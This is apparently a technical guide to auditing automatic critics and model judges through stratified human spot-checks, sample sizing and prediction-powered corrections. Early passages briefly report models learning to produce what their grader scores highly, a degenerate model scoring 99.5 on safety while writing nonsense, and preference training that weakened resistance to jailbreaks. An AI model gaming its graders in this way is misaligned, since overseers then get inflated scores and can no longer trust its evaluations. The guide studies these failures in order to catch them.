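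| Aim | Measure | Starting model | After more ordinary training | After self-improving pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Wins against the starting model | 50.0% | 49.0% | 86.3% |
| Factuality | Average of factuality tests | 42.3 | 44.0 | 57.6 |
| Safety | Average of safety tests | 76.9 | 75.5 | 91.1 |

In the quality and factuality runs, GPT-OSS-120B both chose the training pairs and graded most of the results, so some of the gain could come from the trained models learning to produce what it scores highly. Tests with fixed answers don't have this problem, and scores on them rose less. The average on standard benchmarks rose from 47.6 to 50.8 in the quality run. In the factuality run, accuracy on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, rose from 22.4% to 27.7%. The safety result is more independent, because the Llama judge chose the pairs and GPT-OSS-120B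 only graded the results.

The smaller judge was also reasonably good at choosing pairs for quality. With eight attempts per opening, a model trained on its choices beat the starting model 72.1% of the time, while one trained on GPT-OSS-120B's choices did so 84.3% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B also graded these comparisons, which may have favoured the model it had helped to train. On standard benchmarks, the two trained models were only 1.5 points apart.

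A safety score can also rise because a model has stopped making sense. In one variant without a judge, the team trained the model to imitate its own single attempts, and the model then produced meaningless strings of words and symbols. It scored 99.5 on safety but won only 2% of the quality comparisons.

### From benchmark gains back to the rubric

Preference tuning can exaggerate a feature far beyond anything in the training texts. Geng and colleagues showed this with pairs of answers that differed in their number of bold headings. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B used an average of 5.9 headings per answer. Training it to imitate answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. But when DPO trained it to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two, the average rose to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the preference lowered the average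 to 1.1.

The loss rewards movement in a direction but sets no stopping point. If a critic slightly favours headings, long answers or an encyclopedic tone, and the chosen texts have a little more of that feature in most pairs, the model may end up with far too much of it. A wider margin between the chosen and rejected scores helps if it comes from the property the rubric is meant to measure, but if it comes from style, the model just learns the style more consistently.

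Part of the gain in the Tülu experiment may have come from style. More than a third of it came from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers. The score there rose from 12.2 to 36.1. The other ten benchmarks improved by an average of 4.4 points, and several have fixed answers, so the model learned more than style. A preference for length is unlikely to explain the gain, since the chosen answers were shorter on average than the rejected ones. When GPT-4o relabelled the pairs, the resulting model's AlpacaEval answers were about 200 characters longer, probably because GPT-4o tends to choose long answers.

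The same training made the model easier to trick into giving harmful answers. Its average score for resisting such attempts fell from 90.1 to 74.7, while its benchmark average rose by six points. Geng and colleagues suspect that the pairs taught this weakness, because the Qwen model that wrote the chosen answers is easier to trick than the one that wrote the rejected answers. That can't be the whole explanation, because pairs from two Llama models also lowered the score, to 82.0, even though the Llama model that wrote the chosen answers was the harder of the two to trick. Tülu 3's own preference data lowered it to 79.1, so the prompts that all these datasets share may be part of the cause.

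To test whether pairs have taught a rubric's property, a developer has to measure that property in new texts by the trained model and compare the result with a baseline, such as a second model trained on the same pairs with the good and bad texts in random order. For example, after training on pairs of texts about volcanoes that differ in accuracy, the developer could have both models explain earthquakes and tides to ten-year-olds and have people count the false statements. If both models make the same number, the pairs didn't teach accuracy, even if benchmark scores rose a lot.

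## Designing a human spot-check of score changes

When somebody edits a document and the same critic rescores it, reviewers check whether the new text is better by the rubric. When a new critic rescores an unchanged document, they check which critic's score is closer to the one careful readers would give.

Both changes can happen at once, for example when a team upgrades its critic halfway through a rewriting project. If the old critic scored the original text d and the new critic scored the rewrite d′, the score change has two parts:

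s_new(d′) − s_old(d) = [s_new(d′) − s_new(d)] + [s_new(d) − s_old(d)]

If the critic was replaced between scoring the original and scoring the rewrite, the score change combines the effect of the edit with the effect of the new critic. Suppose the old critic gave the original 2.1 and the new critic gave the rewrite 3.4. If the new critic gives the original 2.9, the edit accounts for 0.5 of the 1.3-point rise and the change of critic accounts for the other 0.8. Separating the two effects requires scoring the originals again with the new critic, which takes little compute.

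Two critics may also use different scales. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a critic trained on some languages can pick good web pages in another. For French pages, the cut-off for the top tenth was 0.045 with a critic trained on French and 0.027 with one trained on Nordic languages. If the second critic replaced the first, a page whose score fell from 0.04 to 0.03 would move into the top tenth. After a replacement, comparing rankings or keep-or-drop decisions is therefore safer than comparing raw scores.

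Human ratings are most useful where the two critics' decisions differ, because only one of the decisions can match the readers' judgment. If the decisions differ on 4% of documents, a random sample of 200 would contain only about eight such cases, so the team should sample them separately. It should also check some documents on which the decisions match, since both critics may be wrong.

### Deciding what to estimate

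In an invented example, a team has rewritten 10,000 documents to support their claims with better sources. A critic scores sourcing from 1 (the text gives no sources) to 5 (a reader could check every important claim). The average score rose by 0.56 points. The team plans to use the 4,000 rewrites whose scores rose by at least 0.5, and it can have people check at most 200 of the 10,000.

In one example, the original says that a volcano last erupted in 1944, and the rewrite adds "according to geological records." The claim now sounds better sourced, but a reader still couldn't check it. A critic that has learned to reward wording that sounds like a citation might raise the score by a point anyway.

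Before drawing the sample, the team should write down which of these it wants to estimate:

- the average human-rated change, meaning how many points people think the rewrites gained
- the share of changes in the right direction, meaning how often people agree with the critic about which version is better sourced
- the error rate at a threshold, for example the share of documents scored 4 or higher that people would score lower.

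A critic can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, it could be right about the direction of nearly every score change and still overstate the average rise by a full point.

The plan also has to say how ties count, because a team that decides this after seeing the results will be tempted to report the higher win rate. In a small blind test for *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), raters compared a model's answers from before and after extra training. One rater preferred the trained model's answer in 77 of 150 pairs, preferred the other in 15 and called 58 ties. The trained model won 51% of all pairs, or 84% of the pairs that had a winner.

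It also helps to write down what result would change the team's decision. If the team would use the rewrites for an average gain of 0.3 points but not for 0.1, the check has to be precise enough to tell those two gains apart.

### Drawing the sample

The team should sort the documents into bands by score change and draw a fixed number at random from each band. A plain random sample might include too many documents with large rises.

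Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, measured the benefit of score bands using datasets that people had already rated in full. They simulated sampling plans, revealed only the ratings each plan would have collected, and compared the resulting estimates with the true average. On three sets of human preferences, sampling without score bands gave 7% to 62% more squared error than sampling from ten bands in proportion to their size.

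For 200 checks, three to five bands are probably enough. With 100 ratings, dividing each of four task groups into ten bands left 30 of the 40 bands with only two ratings each, and five bands per group worked better.

The sample has to include documents whose scores stayed the same or fell, and rewrites the team plans to reject. Some of the rejected rewrites may be improvements that the critic missed, and the audit in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* couldn't detect such misses.

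The spot-check should oversample large score changes and changes that cross the filter's threshold. The critic could be most wrong on large changes, and crossings determine which documents the filter keeps. For example, if 1,000 of the 3,000 documents in a middle band crossed the threshold of 4, reviewers could sample 40 of those and 40 of the other 2,000, for selection probabilities of 4% and 2%.

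The team must record these probabilities, because the analysis needs them to correct for the oversampling. A document with a 2% chance of selection represents 50 documents, and one with a 4% chance represents 25. Weighting can't correct for leaving out documents that had no chance of selection, so *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which describes a software library for drawing such samples, requires every item's uncertainty score to be above zero.

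### Sharing out 200 checks

The usual rule for dividing checks between bands goes back to the statistician Jerzy Neyman in 1934. As *TS-Neyman* (2026) explains, each band gets checks in proportion to its size times its spread:

n_h = n × N_h S_h / Σ N_k S_k

Here n is the total number of checks, N_h is the number of documents in band h, and the spread S_h is the standard deviation of the human-rated changes in that band. If the human-rated change would be nearly the same for almost every document in a band, a few checks are enough to estimate the average.

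The team doesn't know the spreads before anyone has rated anything, so it has to guess. Suppose it expects people to differ little from one document to the next where the critic saw little change, and more where the critic saw a large rise:

| Change in critic's score | Documents | Average change in critic's score | Expected spread | Size × spread | Checks | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
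| Below 0.5, including falls | 6,000 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 3,000 | 80 | 1.3% |
| From 0.5 to just under 1.5 | 3,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3,000 | 80 | 2.7% |
| 1.5 or more | 1,000 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1,500 | 40 | 4.0% |

The products add up to 7,500, so the lowest band gets 200 × 3,000/7,500 = 80 checks. Each checked document represents 75 documents in the lowest band, 37.5 in the middle band and 25 in the top band.

Dividing the 200 checks in proportion to band size would give the bands 120, 60 and 20 checks. If the expected spreads are right, 200 checks divided by Neyman's rule estimate the average change as precisely as 240 divided proportionally. But if the critic missed so many real improvements in the lowest band that the true spread there is 1.0, the same Neyman plan is only as precise as 182 proportional checks.

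Real data show the same risk on a larger scale. Liu and colleagues used automatic scores to allocate human checks for 19 question-answering systems. The squared error ranged from 49.5% lower to 71.7% higher than with proportional sampling. In the worst case, the automatic scores in the top band were nearly all close to 1, so the rule cut the checks in that band from 25 to five, although people had rejected 23% of its answers.

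In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) found that Neyman's rule improved little on proportional allocation, even with perfect knowledge of the spreads. They estimated GPT-5.5's accuracy on a multiple-choice exam from 200 checked answers, with bands based on the model's stated confidence. The typical error was 2.5 percentage points with proportional allocation and 2.4 with Neyman's rule. Giving every band the same number of checks raised the error to 4.6 points because it put too many checks in small bands.

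Proportional allocation therefore seems the best default when the team wants only an overall average. If the team also wants to report on the top band, the plan in the table is easier to justify, because 20 checks would be very few for that band.

A pilot can replace guesses about the spreads with estimates, but reusing its ratings in the final estimate can make the intervals unreliable. Liu and colleagues simulated plans in which early ratings both set the later allocation and counted towards the result. Intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 75% to 91% of the time, depending on the system. The simplest remedy is to leave the pilot ratings out of the final estimate.

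The critic's scores are a poor guide to how much human ratings will vary within a band. Each band groups documents with similar score changes, so those changes can't vary much within it, even if human ratings do. If the team plans to combine human ratings with the critic's scores, the relevant spread is that of the differences between the two. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) gives an example with two groups, in which the group where a model judge predicts human ratings well needs 33 human reviews and the other needs 61.

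### What the largest changes leave out

A spot-check should include a random sample, even if the documents that moved most are also read. Turki and colleagues inspected the top 20 rises and falls in rank instead of a random sample when they compared a critic trained on French with one trained on many languages. One of the documents was grammatical nonsense that included the phrase "a bottle of life in the". The French critic ranked it 65,072nd and the multilingual critic ranked it 18,768,564th.

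The researchers took this as a sign that multilingual embeddings help a critic recognise whether a text makes sense. But both critics used the same multilingual embedding model, so the embeddings alone can't explain the difference. The critics differed in their training languages and their examples of good text.

The researchers then tested the idea on thousands of samples of generated nonsense. The multilingual critic's advantage was much smaller in Spanish than in French, and it had no advantage in Chinese, so a general claim based on the one French document would have been wrong.

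A document can move more than 18 million places only if one critic ranks it near the top and the other near the bottom. Such documents can reveal that a kind of error exists, but they don't show how common it is. They may also have little in common with documents near the threshold, where a small change in score can reverse a decision.

In the sourcing example, the 200 largest rises would all come from the top band, so checking only those would teach the team nothing about the 3,000 middle-band rewrites it plans to use or the 6,000 it plans to reject. If a fifth of the rejected rewrites were real improvements, the team would be throwing away 1,200 good texts. Checking 80 rejected rewrites at random would turn up about 16 of them.

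The largest rises are the most likely to contain a chance scoring error, so the critic will usually look worse on them than it is elsewhere. The same caution applies to Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's sample of large changes. A team can still read 20 extreme cases to look for new kinds of error, as long as it keeps them separate from the 200 random checks.

### What the raters see

In the sourcing example, raters see the original and the rewrite side by side, labeled A and B in random order. They don't see the critic's scores or any marks that reveal which version is new. They give each version a sourcing score from 1 to 5, then choose the better-sourced version or "no difference". They also tick a box if a source doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim. A critic that reads only the document can't check either of these.

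The team hides the scores because a rater who knows the critic gave one version a 4 may look for reasons to agree. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany et al., 2026) measured this effect in language models acting as judges. Including a wrong earlier label in the prompt prevented 48% of the corrections the judges would otherwise have made and turned 10% of their correct verdicts into the wrong label. The study didn't test people, but hiding the scores takes almost no effort.

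Random order guards against raters favouring the text on the left. *HumanCtrl-Bench* (2026), a test of models that generate video with sound, used an automatic judge to compare pairs of outputs in both orders. Its verdicts on which output had done the task better conflicted in 39% of pairs. People may be more consistent, but if the rewrite always appeared on the right, even a weak preference for one side would look like an effect of the rewriting.

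Side-by-side rating makes small differences easier to measure. In listening tests for *SAM Audio* (2025), a model that separates sounds in a recording, rating clips side by side narrowed the confidence intervals for differences between systems by up to about 20%. Listeners also agreed more with each other when they scored both clips and then stated a preference. This took about two minutes per pair, compared with one minute for a preference alone.

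However, the method affects the scores themselves. In the same tests, a clip got a lower score when it appeared beside a better one, and adding the preference question widened the average difference by about 0.15 points. If sourcing ratings behave the same way, people's ratings could exaggerate the average gain enough to matter when compared with the critic's 0.56.

Scores from a side-by-side form are unsuitable for measuring errors at a threshold because a filter scores each document alone, and raters should do the same. The team could give some of the rewrites to other raters, who score them without seeing the originals. When one critic replaces another, raters checking the change also score each text alone, using the rubric and without seeing either critic's score.

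### Noticing a difference and preferring one side

People can notice that two versions differ without thinking either is better. In *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement*, Jepsen and Jensen (2026) measured whether people noticed a difference separately from which version they preferred. They tested 92 volunteers with clean reference recordings and recordings of speech from which four systems had removed noise.

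A triangle test measured whether people could hear a difference. Each listener heard three clips of the same sentence, two of them identical, and had to pick the odd one out. Listeners were right in 70% of 2,541 trials, compared with the third expected from guessing. In a separate test, listeners heard two clips and chose the one they would prefer for everyday listening, or "no preference". They expressed a preference 68% of the time.

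The two percentages look alike, but the triangle test includes lucky guesses. If listeners who heard no difference guessed at random, the share of trials in which they really heard one is:

(0.70 − 1/3)/(1 − 1/3) = 0.55

Listeners therefore stated a preference more often than they seem to have heard a difference, so some of those preferences were probably arbitrary. Picking one clip out of three may also be harder than comparing two, in which case the 55% estimate is too low.

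Listeners can state preferences without agreeing with each other. In comparisons among three of the systems, they chose a side in many trials, but neither system in any pair was a clear favourite.

Raters usually notice edits to text, because an added citation is easy to see. But they may prefer a rewrite because it reads more smoothly, so the form should ask which version is better sourced rather than which one they prefer.

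The team should also keep separate counts of "original", "rewrite" and "no difference" answers, because they help explain an average human-rated change close to zero. If most answers are "no difference", the critic is probably responding to something that readers don't count as sourcing. If the answers split evenly between the original and the rewrite, readers see a difference but disagree about it. The rubric may be unclear, or rewriting may help some documents and harm others.

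### Repeats and identical pairs

A second person should rate some of the pairs independently, with the order reversed. In the sourcing example, the team picks 50 of the 200 pairs at random, because choosing only the difficult ones would make agreement look worse than it is.

Agreement matters because human mistakes bias the result. Choi and colleagues give a formula for the share of cases that people will mark as correct:

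r = h × θ + f × (1 − θ)

θ is the true share, h is the chance that a rater recognises a correct case, and f is the chance that a rater wrongly accepts an incorrect one. Suppose 70% of rewrites are really better sourced, and raters recognise 90% of those but also see an improvement in 10% of the others. They will report an improvement in 0.63 + 0.03 = 66% of rewrites. Adding more pairs makes this estimate more precise but brings it no closer to 70%. Giving raters better instructions or discussing their disagreements might reduce the error.

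Pairs of identical items show how often raters choose a side when there is no difference. The idea comes from food research. *Paired preference data with a no-preference option* (Christensen, Ennis and colleagues, 2014) describes it as well established that a sizable proportion of people report a preference between identical samples, even when they can answer "no preference". *Paired Preference Tests* (Sung, Lee and colleagues, 2011) used such "placebo" pairs as a baseline for the real pairs and to identify people who avoid the "no preference" option.

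A reliable baseline requires many identical pairs. Christensen and colleagues showed that one published test gives too many false positives unless the baseline comes from a very large sample. If the sourcing team includes 20 identical pairs and raters choose a side in four of them, the true rate could be from about 6% to 44%. Twenty pairs are enough to catch a careless rater but too few to correct the main result.

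Exact copies are also easy to recognise when the texts are short, so the team could replace some of them with pairs that differ only in wording unrelated to sources. "No difference" is still the right answer for these pairs.

With 50 repeats and 20 control pairs, the raters have 270 pairs to read. At five minutes each, that is about 22 hours of work.

When a team replaces its critic, the spot-check needs a separate control, because retraining alone changes some scores by chance. Turki and colleagues retrained their French critic on a different random sample of training documents. A language model trained on the data selected by the retrained critic had an average benchmark accuracy 0.8 percentage points lower than before, a loss of more than half the gain from filtering. A team can retrain its old critic in the same way and count how many keep-or-drop decisions change. If the new critic changes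 no more decisions than that, there may be little for people to check.

### How many pairs are enough

For a simple random sample, the number of pairs needed to estimate a share θ is:

n = θ(1 − θ)/τ²

Here τ is the standard error the team will accept, and a 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that. If the team expects about 70% of changes to be in the right direction and wants a margin of 5 percentage points, τ is 0.0255 and n is 323. With 200 pairs, the margin is 6.4 points, and for the 40 pairs in the top band alone, it is 14 points.

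A team may only want to know whether people prefer the rewrites at all. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a rule for this:

n ≈ 2.63/δ²

Here δ is how far the true share is from 50%. With this many judgements, a real preference of this size will produce a statistically significant result 90% of the time. Only pairs in which the rater chose a side count toward the number of judgements.

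| Aim | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| Estimate a share near 70% to within 10 points | 81 |
| Estimate a share near 70% to within 5 points | 323 |
| Detect a preference if the true share is 60% | 263 |
| Detect a preference if the true share is 55% | 1,052 |
| Show that an error rate is below about 3%, if no errors turn up | 100 |
| Show that an error rate is below about 1%, if no errors turn up | 300 |

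By Lee's rule, 200 judgements can reliably detect a preference if the preferred option's true share is at least about 61%. If raters answer "no difference" as often as the rater who called 58 of 150 pairs ties, only about 123 judgements remain, and the true share has to be at least about 65%. Lee recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 judgements to test whether the main check is feasible.

A check that finds no significant preference doesn't show that the versions are equally good. Lee found that 17.6% of well-tested pairs of chatbots on a public comparison site were within 10 points of an even split. If one chatbot wins 56% of the time, it takes about 730 judgements to detect that preference reliably. Lee also proved that when small differences are spread across all kinds of prompts, no way of dividing up the judgements can make up for having too few.

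Rare errors need a different calculation. If the true error rate were 3%, a sample of 100 would contain no errors about 5% of the time, so finding none in 100 still allows a rate of about 3%. For a sample of n with no errors, the upper limit on the rate is roughly 3/n. If raters find no invented sources among the 40 rewrites they check in the top band, the rate there could still be about 7%, or 70 of the 1,000 documents.

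These formulas assume a simple random sample in which people rate each pair independently. They are good enough for planning, but a sample that draws unequally from the bands needs its own margins of error.

### Checking directly or calibrating a judge

Instead of checking rewrites directly, a team could use its human ratings to measure how often a model judge is wrong, then have the judge rate all 10,000 pairs and correct the total. Choi and colleagues compared the two approaches. Let q be the share of pairs in which the judge sees an improvement. If h and f now describe the judge's answers instead of a rater's, the true share is:

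θ = (q − f)/(h − f)

The difference h − f shows how well the judge separates good rewrites from bad ones. When it is small, dividing by it magnifies every error in the estimates of h and f.

Suppose 70% of the rewrites are improvements, and the judge accepts 90% of those but also 30% of the rest. The judge would then be right 84% of the time. Estimating θ to within 5 points would take about 515 human ratings by Choi's formula, compared with 323 for a direct check. If the judge accepted only 10% of the rest, 216 ratings would be enough.

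In practice, few judges were that good. Choi and colleagues had each of eight models judge the other seven models' answers to a multiple-choice exam, for 56 combinations of judge and model. Using the judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only six of them, and never did on a second exam with questions about images. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when it judged GPT-5.5's answers, but calibrating it would take four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly.

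The comparison favours the judge because it assumes that the judge's ratings are free and that the team can easily find enough right and wrong answers to measure both error rates. After adding the cost of running the judge, the most favourable of the six combinations saved money only if a human label cost more than about 9 cents, and the least favourable only if it cost more than about $21.50.

The exact figures may not apply to sourcing, which is partly a matter of judgement, because they come from exam questions with known answers. Choi and colleagues also considered only one way of using a judge, in which human labels are used only to measure its error rates. For 200 checks, rating the rewrites directly is the safer choice. The team can still compare those ratings with the critic's scores afterwards.

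## Analysing a spot-check

The analysis starts with the human ratings alone. In the sourcing example, the team had people check 200 of its 10,000 rewrites. Suppose these were the results:

| Change in critic's score | Documents | Checked | Average human-rated change | Better | No difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5, including falls | 6,000 | 80 | 0.05 | 10 | 64 | 6 |
| From 0.5 to just under 1.5 | 3,000 | 80 | 0.50 | 42 | 26 | 12 |
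| 1.5 or more | 1,000 | 40 | 1.00 | 26 | 8 | 6 |

The plain average of the 200 human-rated changes is 0.42 points. That is too high for the whole set, because the team deliberately checked more of the large rises. Each pair should count for the number of documents it represents, which is the same as weighting each band's average by the band's size:

(6,000 × 0.05 + 3,000 × 0.50 + 1,000 × 1.00)/10,000 = 0.28

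The standard error comes from the spread of the ratings within each band:

SE = √(Σ (N_h/N)² × S_h²/n_h)

Here N_h/N is the band's share of all documents, S_h is the standard deviation of its human-rated changes, and n_h is its number of checks. If the standard deviations are what the team expected (0.5, 1.0 and 1.5), the standard error is 0.053 and the 95% interval is 0.18 to 0.38. The critic's average rise of 0.56 is well above that interval.

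The team plans to use only the 4,000 rewrites in the upper two bands, so it needs an estimate for them too. The weighted average for these rewrites is 0.63 points, with an interval from 0.42 to 0.83. The critic's average for the same rewrites was 1.25. Some of that gap is regression to the mean, since the team picked these rewrites for their high scores, and some may be a bias towards wording that sounds like a citation.

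### Testing the direction

A sign test checks whether people prefer the rewrites more often than chance would explain. It ignores ties and the size of each change. If there were no real preference, each remaining pair would be like the toss of a fair coin. In the top band, people preferred the rewrite in 26 of 32 pairs. In 32 tosses, a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven, in either direction, about once in 2,000 tries (p = 0.0005). In the lowest band, the split was 10 to 6 (p = 0.45), which is not good evidence of a preference either way.

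The test drops ties, so 26 wins and 6 losses give the same p-value whether raters saw no difference in 8 other pairs or in 800. The team should therefore report the shares of wins, ties and losses, weighted by band. In this example, about 30% of all the rewrites are better, 60% are no different and 10% are worse. Without the weights, the share of better rewrites would appear to be 39%.

The average change can also be positive while the sign test favours the originals, for example if most rewrites are slightly worse and a few are much better.

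Fifty of the 200 pairs have a second rating. The team should average the two ratings for each of these pairs first, so that each pair counts once. Treating the 250 ratings as independent would make the interval narrower without adding any new documents. If the two raters preferred opposite sides, the simplest rule is to count the pair as a tie.

A spot-check can give a very small p-value even when only a few people did the rating. *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026) had four raters compare AI and human consultations on simulated cases. The AI's consultation scored higher in 107 pairs, the same in 3 and lower in 5, and the sign test gave a p-value below 10⁻²⁰. But the raters overlapped on some cases, so the 115 pairs weren't all independent. The paper therefore repeated the analysis without each rater in turn,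 and the AI came out ahead every time. The raters agreed on the direction of the difference but not on its size, which averaged 0.64 points for one rater and 2.34 for another.

*Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) measured how much a score depends on who gives it. Reviewers scored recordings of an AI agent over many fortnights. The fortnight alone explained only 1.4% of the variation in scores, while the fortnight and the reviewer together explained 16.2%. Reviewers disagreed about questions of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, but hardly at all about whether something had happened, such as the video freezing. In the sourcing check, raters will probably disagree more about the 1-to-5 score than about whether a source exists.

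Comparing two versions of a document partly solves this problem, because a strict rater marks down both versions and the strictness cancels out. A rater who cares more than the others about citations will still report larger gains. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that p-values rise when the analysis accounts for differences between raters, and that collecting more ratings per item can be an efficient way to reach a significant result. A team with only two or three raters should at least report each rater's average.

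### Combining 200 ratings with 10,000 scores

Even badly biased critic scores can make the human estimate more precise. The method, prediction-powered inference, combines a few human ratings with many model scores and corrects the model's average error. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) adapts it to comparisons between two machine translation systems. Here the original and the rewrite take the place of the two systems.

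The basic version needs a simple random sample, so take a different team that has 10,200 rewrites and picks 200 of them completely at random. For each rewrite, y is the human-rated change and f is the change in the critic's score. The estimate is:

estimate = ȳ + λ × (f̄_unrated − f̄_rated)

The bars mark averages. If the critic's changes happen to be larger in the rated sample than elsewhere, the sample probably contains too many good rewrites, so the formula lowers the human average slightly. The weight λ controls the size of this adjustment.

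A constant bias in the critic doesn't affect the estimate, because it adds the same amount to both of the critic's averages. Random selection gives the rated and unrated rewrites the same expected critic change, so the estimate is right on average for any λ chosen in advance.

To find the best λ, let L be the number of rated pairs and U the number of unrated ones. Let σ_y and σ_f be the standard deviations of the human and critic changes, and ρ the correlation between them. The two groups are separate random samples, so their variances add:

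variance = (σ_y² − 2λρσ_yσ_f + λ²σ_f²)/L + λ²σ_f²/U

This is smallest when:

λ = ρσ_y/(σ_f × (1 + L/U))

Putting that value back into the variance gives:

variance = (σ_y²/L) × (1 − ρ² × U/(L + U))

The first factor is the variance from human ratings alone. When there are far more unrated pairs than rated ones, U/(L + U) is close to 1, so the critic reduces the variance by a fraction of about ρ².

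Suppose the critic's average change is 0.80 on the 10,000 unrated pairs and 0.84 on the 200 rated ones. The human average is 0.35. The standard deviations are 0.8 for the critic and 1.0 for people, and the correlation is 0.6. Then:

λ = 0.6 × 1.0/(0.8 × 1.02) = 0.735

estimate = 0.35 + 0.735 × (0.80 − 0.84) = 0.32

Adding the critic to the human ratings lowers the standard error from 0.071 to 0.057 and narrows the 95% interval from 0.21–0.49 to 0.21–0.43. Reaching the same precision without the critic would take about 309 human ratings instead of 200, so the critic reduces the number of ratings needed by 35%, close to ρ² = 36%. The estimate moves from 0.35 to 0.32, slightly away from the critic's own average of 0.80.

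The correlation that matters is between the critic's score changes and people's, and it can be much lower than the correlation between their scores. Suppose people's scores for the originals have a variance of 1, the real gains from rewriting have a variance of 0.1, and the critic adds an independent error with a variance of 0.25 to every score. The critic's scores for the originals would then have a correlation of 0.89 with people's, which squares to 0.80. But each score change contains two errors, one from each version, so the correlation between changes is only 0.41, which squares to 0.17. A team that relied on the correlation between scores would expect to save 80% of its human ratings but would save only 17%.

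Gao and colleagues tested the method on six sets of translations that people had already rated in full. They repeatedly drew 20 to 200 rated examples and 800 unrated ones, then compared the estimates with the true difference between the two systems. Intervals based only on one automatic metric's scores were meant to contain the true difference 95% of the time but did so about 30% of the time. Prediction-powered intervals using the same metric contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals from human ratings alone. Having people rate both systems on the same inputs also helped in nearly every case. Using separate inputs raised the variance of the human-only estimates by 16% to 181% on average, depending on the dataset.

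The method is less reliable with small samples. The team has to estimate λ from the same ratings it uses for the interval, which can make the interval too narrow. For small samples, Gao and colleagues recommend a permutation test. The test repeatedly picks pairs at random, reverses the signs of both the human and critic changes in those pairs, and recalculates the estimate. This shows how often chance alone gives an estimate as large as the original. The test assumes the changes are spread symmetrically around their average. The method also doesn't account for disagreement between raters.

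### The same correction in a banded sample

The team with the sourcing example can't use the simple formula, because its sample contains too many large rises. It has to make the adjustment within each band and then weight the bands by size:

estimate = Σ (N_h/N) × [ȳ_h + λ_h × (f̄_h,all − f̄_h,rated)]

Here f̄_h,all is the critic's average change over the whole band. It plays the role of the unrated average in the simple formula.

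The gain will probably be small. Sorting documents into bands by the critic's score change already uses most of the information in that score. When Liu and colleagues divided their data into ten bands per group, even the best possible linear correction reduced the squared error by only 1% to 5%. When they estimated a separate λ for each band from the available ratings, the correction increased the error by 3% to 9% on their preference data. Without score bands, the same kind of correction reduced the error by 5% to 38%. A few wide bands leave more room for improvement than ten narrow ones, but the weighted human average is a good default for a banded sample.

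### Why high agreement isn't enough

Many researchers check that a model judge agrees well with people on a small sample, then run ordinary statistical tests on the judge's scores for everything else. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) shows how badly this can go wrong and presents evalstats, a software package that applies prediction-powered corrections to common tests.

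Arawjo simulated biased judges in experiments where the groups under comparison didn't differ. A sound test should find a false difference 5% of the time. With scores on a rating scale, tests on raw judge scores were most misleading when weighted kappa was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers often describe as almost perfect agreement. The false-positive rate returned to normal only above 0.99. With yes-or-no scores, a higher kappa lowered the risk, but the false-positive rate was still about 37% at a kappa of 0.81.

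A likely reason is that a small bias towards one group hardly affects overall agreement, but is easier to detect and to mistake for a real effect when the judge has little random error. The risk grows with the number of scores. In the random-sample example, the critic's average change over 10,000 pairs has a standard error of 0.008. If the critic scored text in the rewriting model's style 0.02 points too high, a test on its scores would show a significant improvement even if no text had improved.

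The paper includes an example with real essays by American students learning English. Two trained raters had scored all 860 essays, and their scores showed no significant difference between four topics (p = 0.47). Six language models from different providers also scored the essays, and Arawjo averaged their scores. On a random sample of 30 essays per topic, weighted kappa between the models and the raters was 0.66, which counts as substantial agreement. But the models' scores for all the essays differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002). The models had overrated one topic by 0.15 points and underrated another by 0.06. After correction with the raters' scores for the 120 sampled essays, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). Arawjo repeated the correction with 300 different random samples, and it gave false positives 5% of the time, as it should.

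A judge's bias can also hide a real improvement. In a simulated example, a judge that preferred long answers rated plainly written answers 0.08 points lower than wordier ones on a 25-point scale, although the plain answers were about 1.5 points better. Correcting for the bias with 15 human ratings per version gave an estimated gain of 1.43 points. Fifteen ratings are not always enough, though, because the correction revealed the improvement in only about 63% of repeated draws.

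evalstats reports no corrected results with fewer than 15 human labels per group, and Arawjo recommends at least 30. The paper also suggests aiming for a squared correlation of at least 0.4 and ignoring the judge's scores if it is below 0.2. These are rules of thumb, and the 0.36 in the random-sample example still saves more than 100 ratings. Two other precautions apply to any critic. The spot-check ratings have to stay separate from those used to tune the critic or its prompt. And if the critic happens to match people exactly on a small sample, the correction will wrongly treat it as perfect.

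### Right order, wrong scale

A critic may rank texts reasonably well and still be useless for estimating how many are good enough. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, Lyu and Thompson (2026) compared 33 setups of language-model judges with workers who had rated AI answers to tasks from their own occupations. The workers rated answers from 1 to 9, where 7 meant just good enough to use without edits. The test set had 4,501 ratings.

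All 33 judges ranked answers better than chance, although the best matched the workers' order in only 66% of pairs. Workers found 61.1% of the answers acceptable, while the judges accepted between 3.0% and 97.9%. Two judges that each put about 60% of pairs in the right order gave average scores 4.4 points apart.

Even if a judge's average score is correct, the share of answers it scores above a threshold may be wrong. One judge scored answers only 0.12 points higher than the workers did on average, but it accepted 78.4% of them. Its scores were bunched near the threshold, so small errors moved many answers across it.

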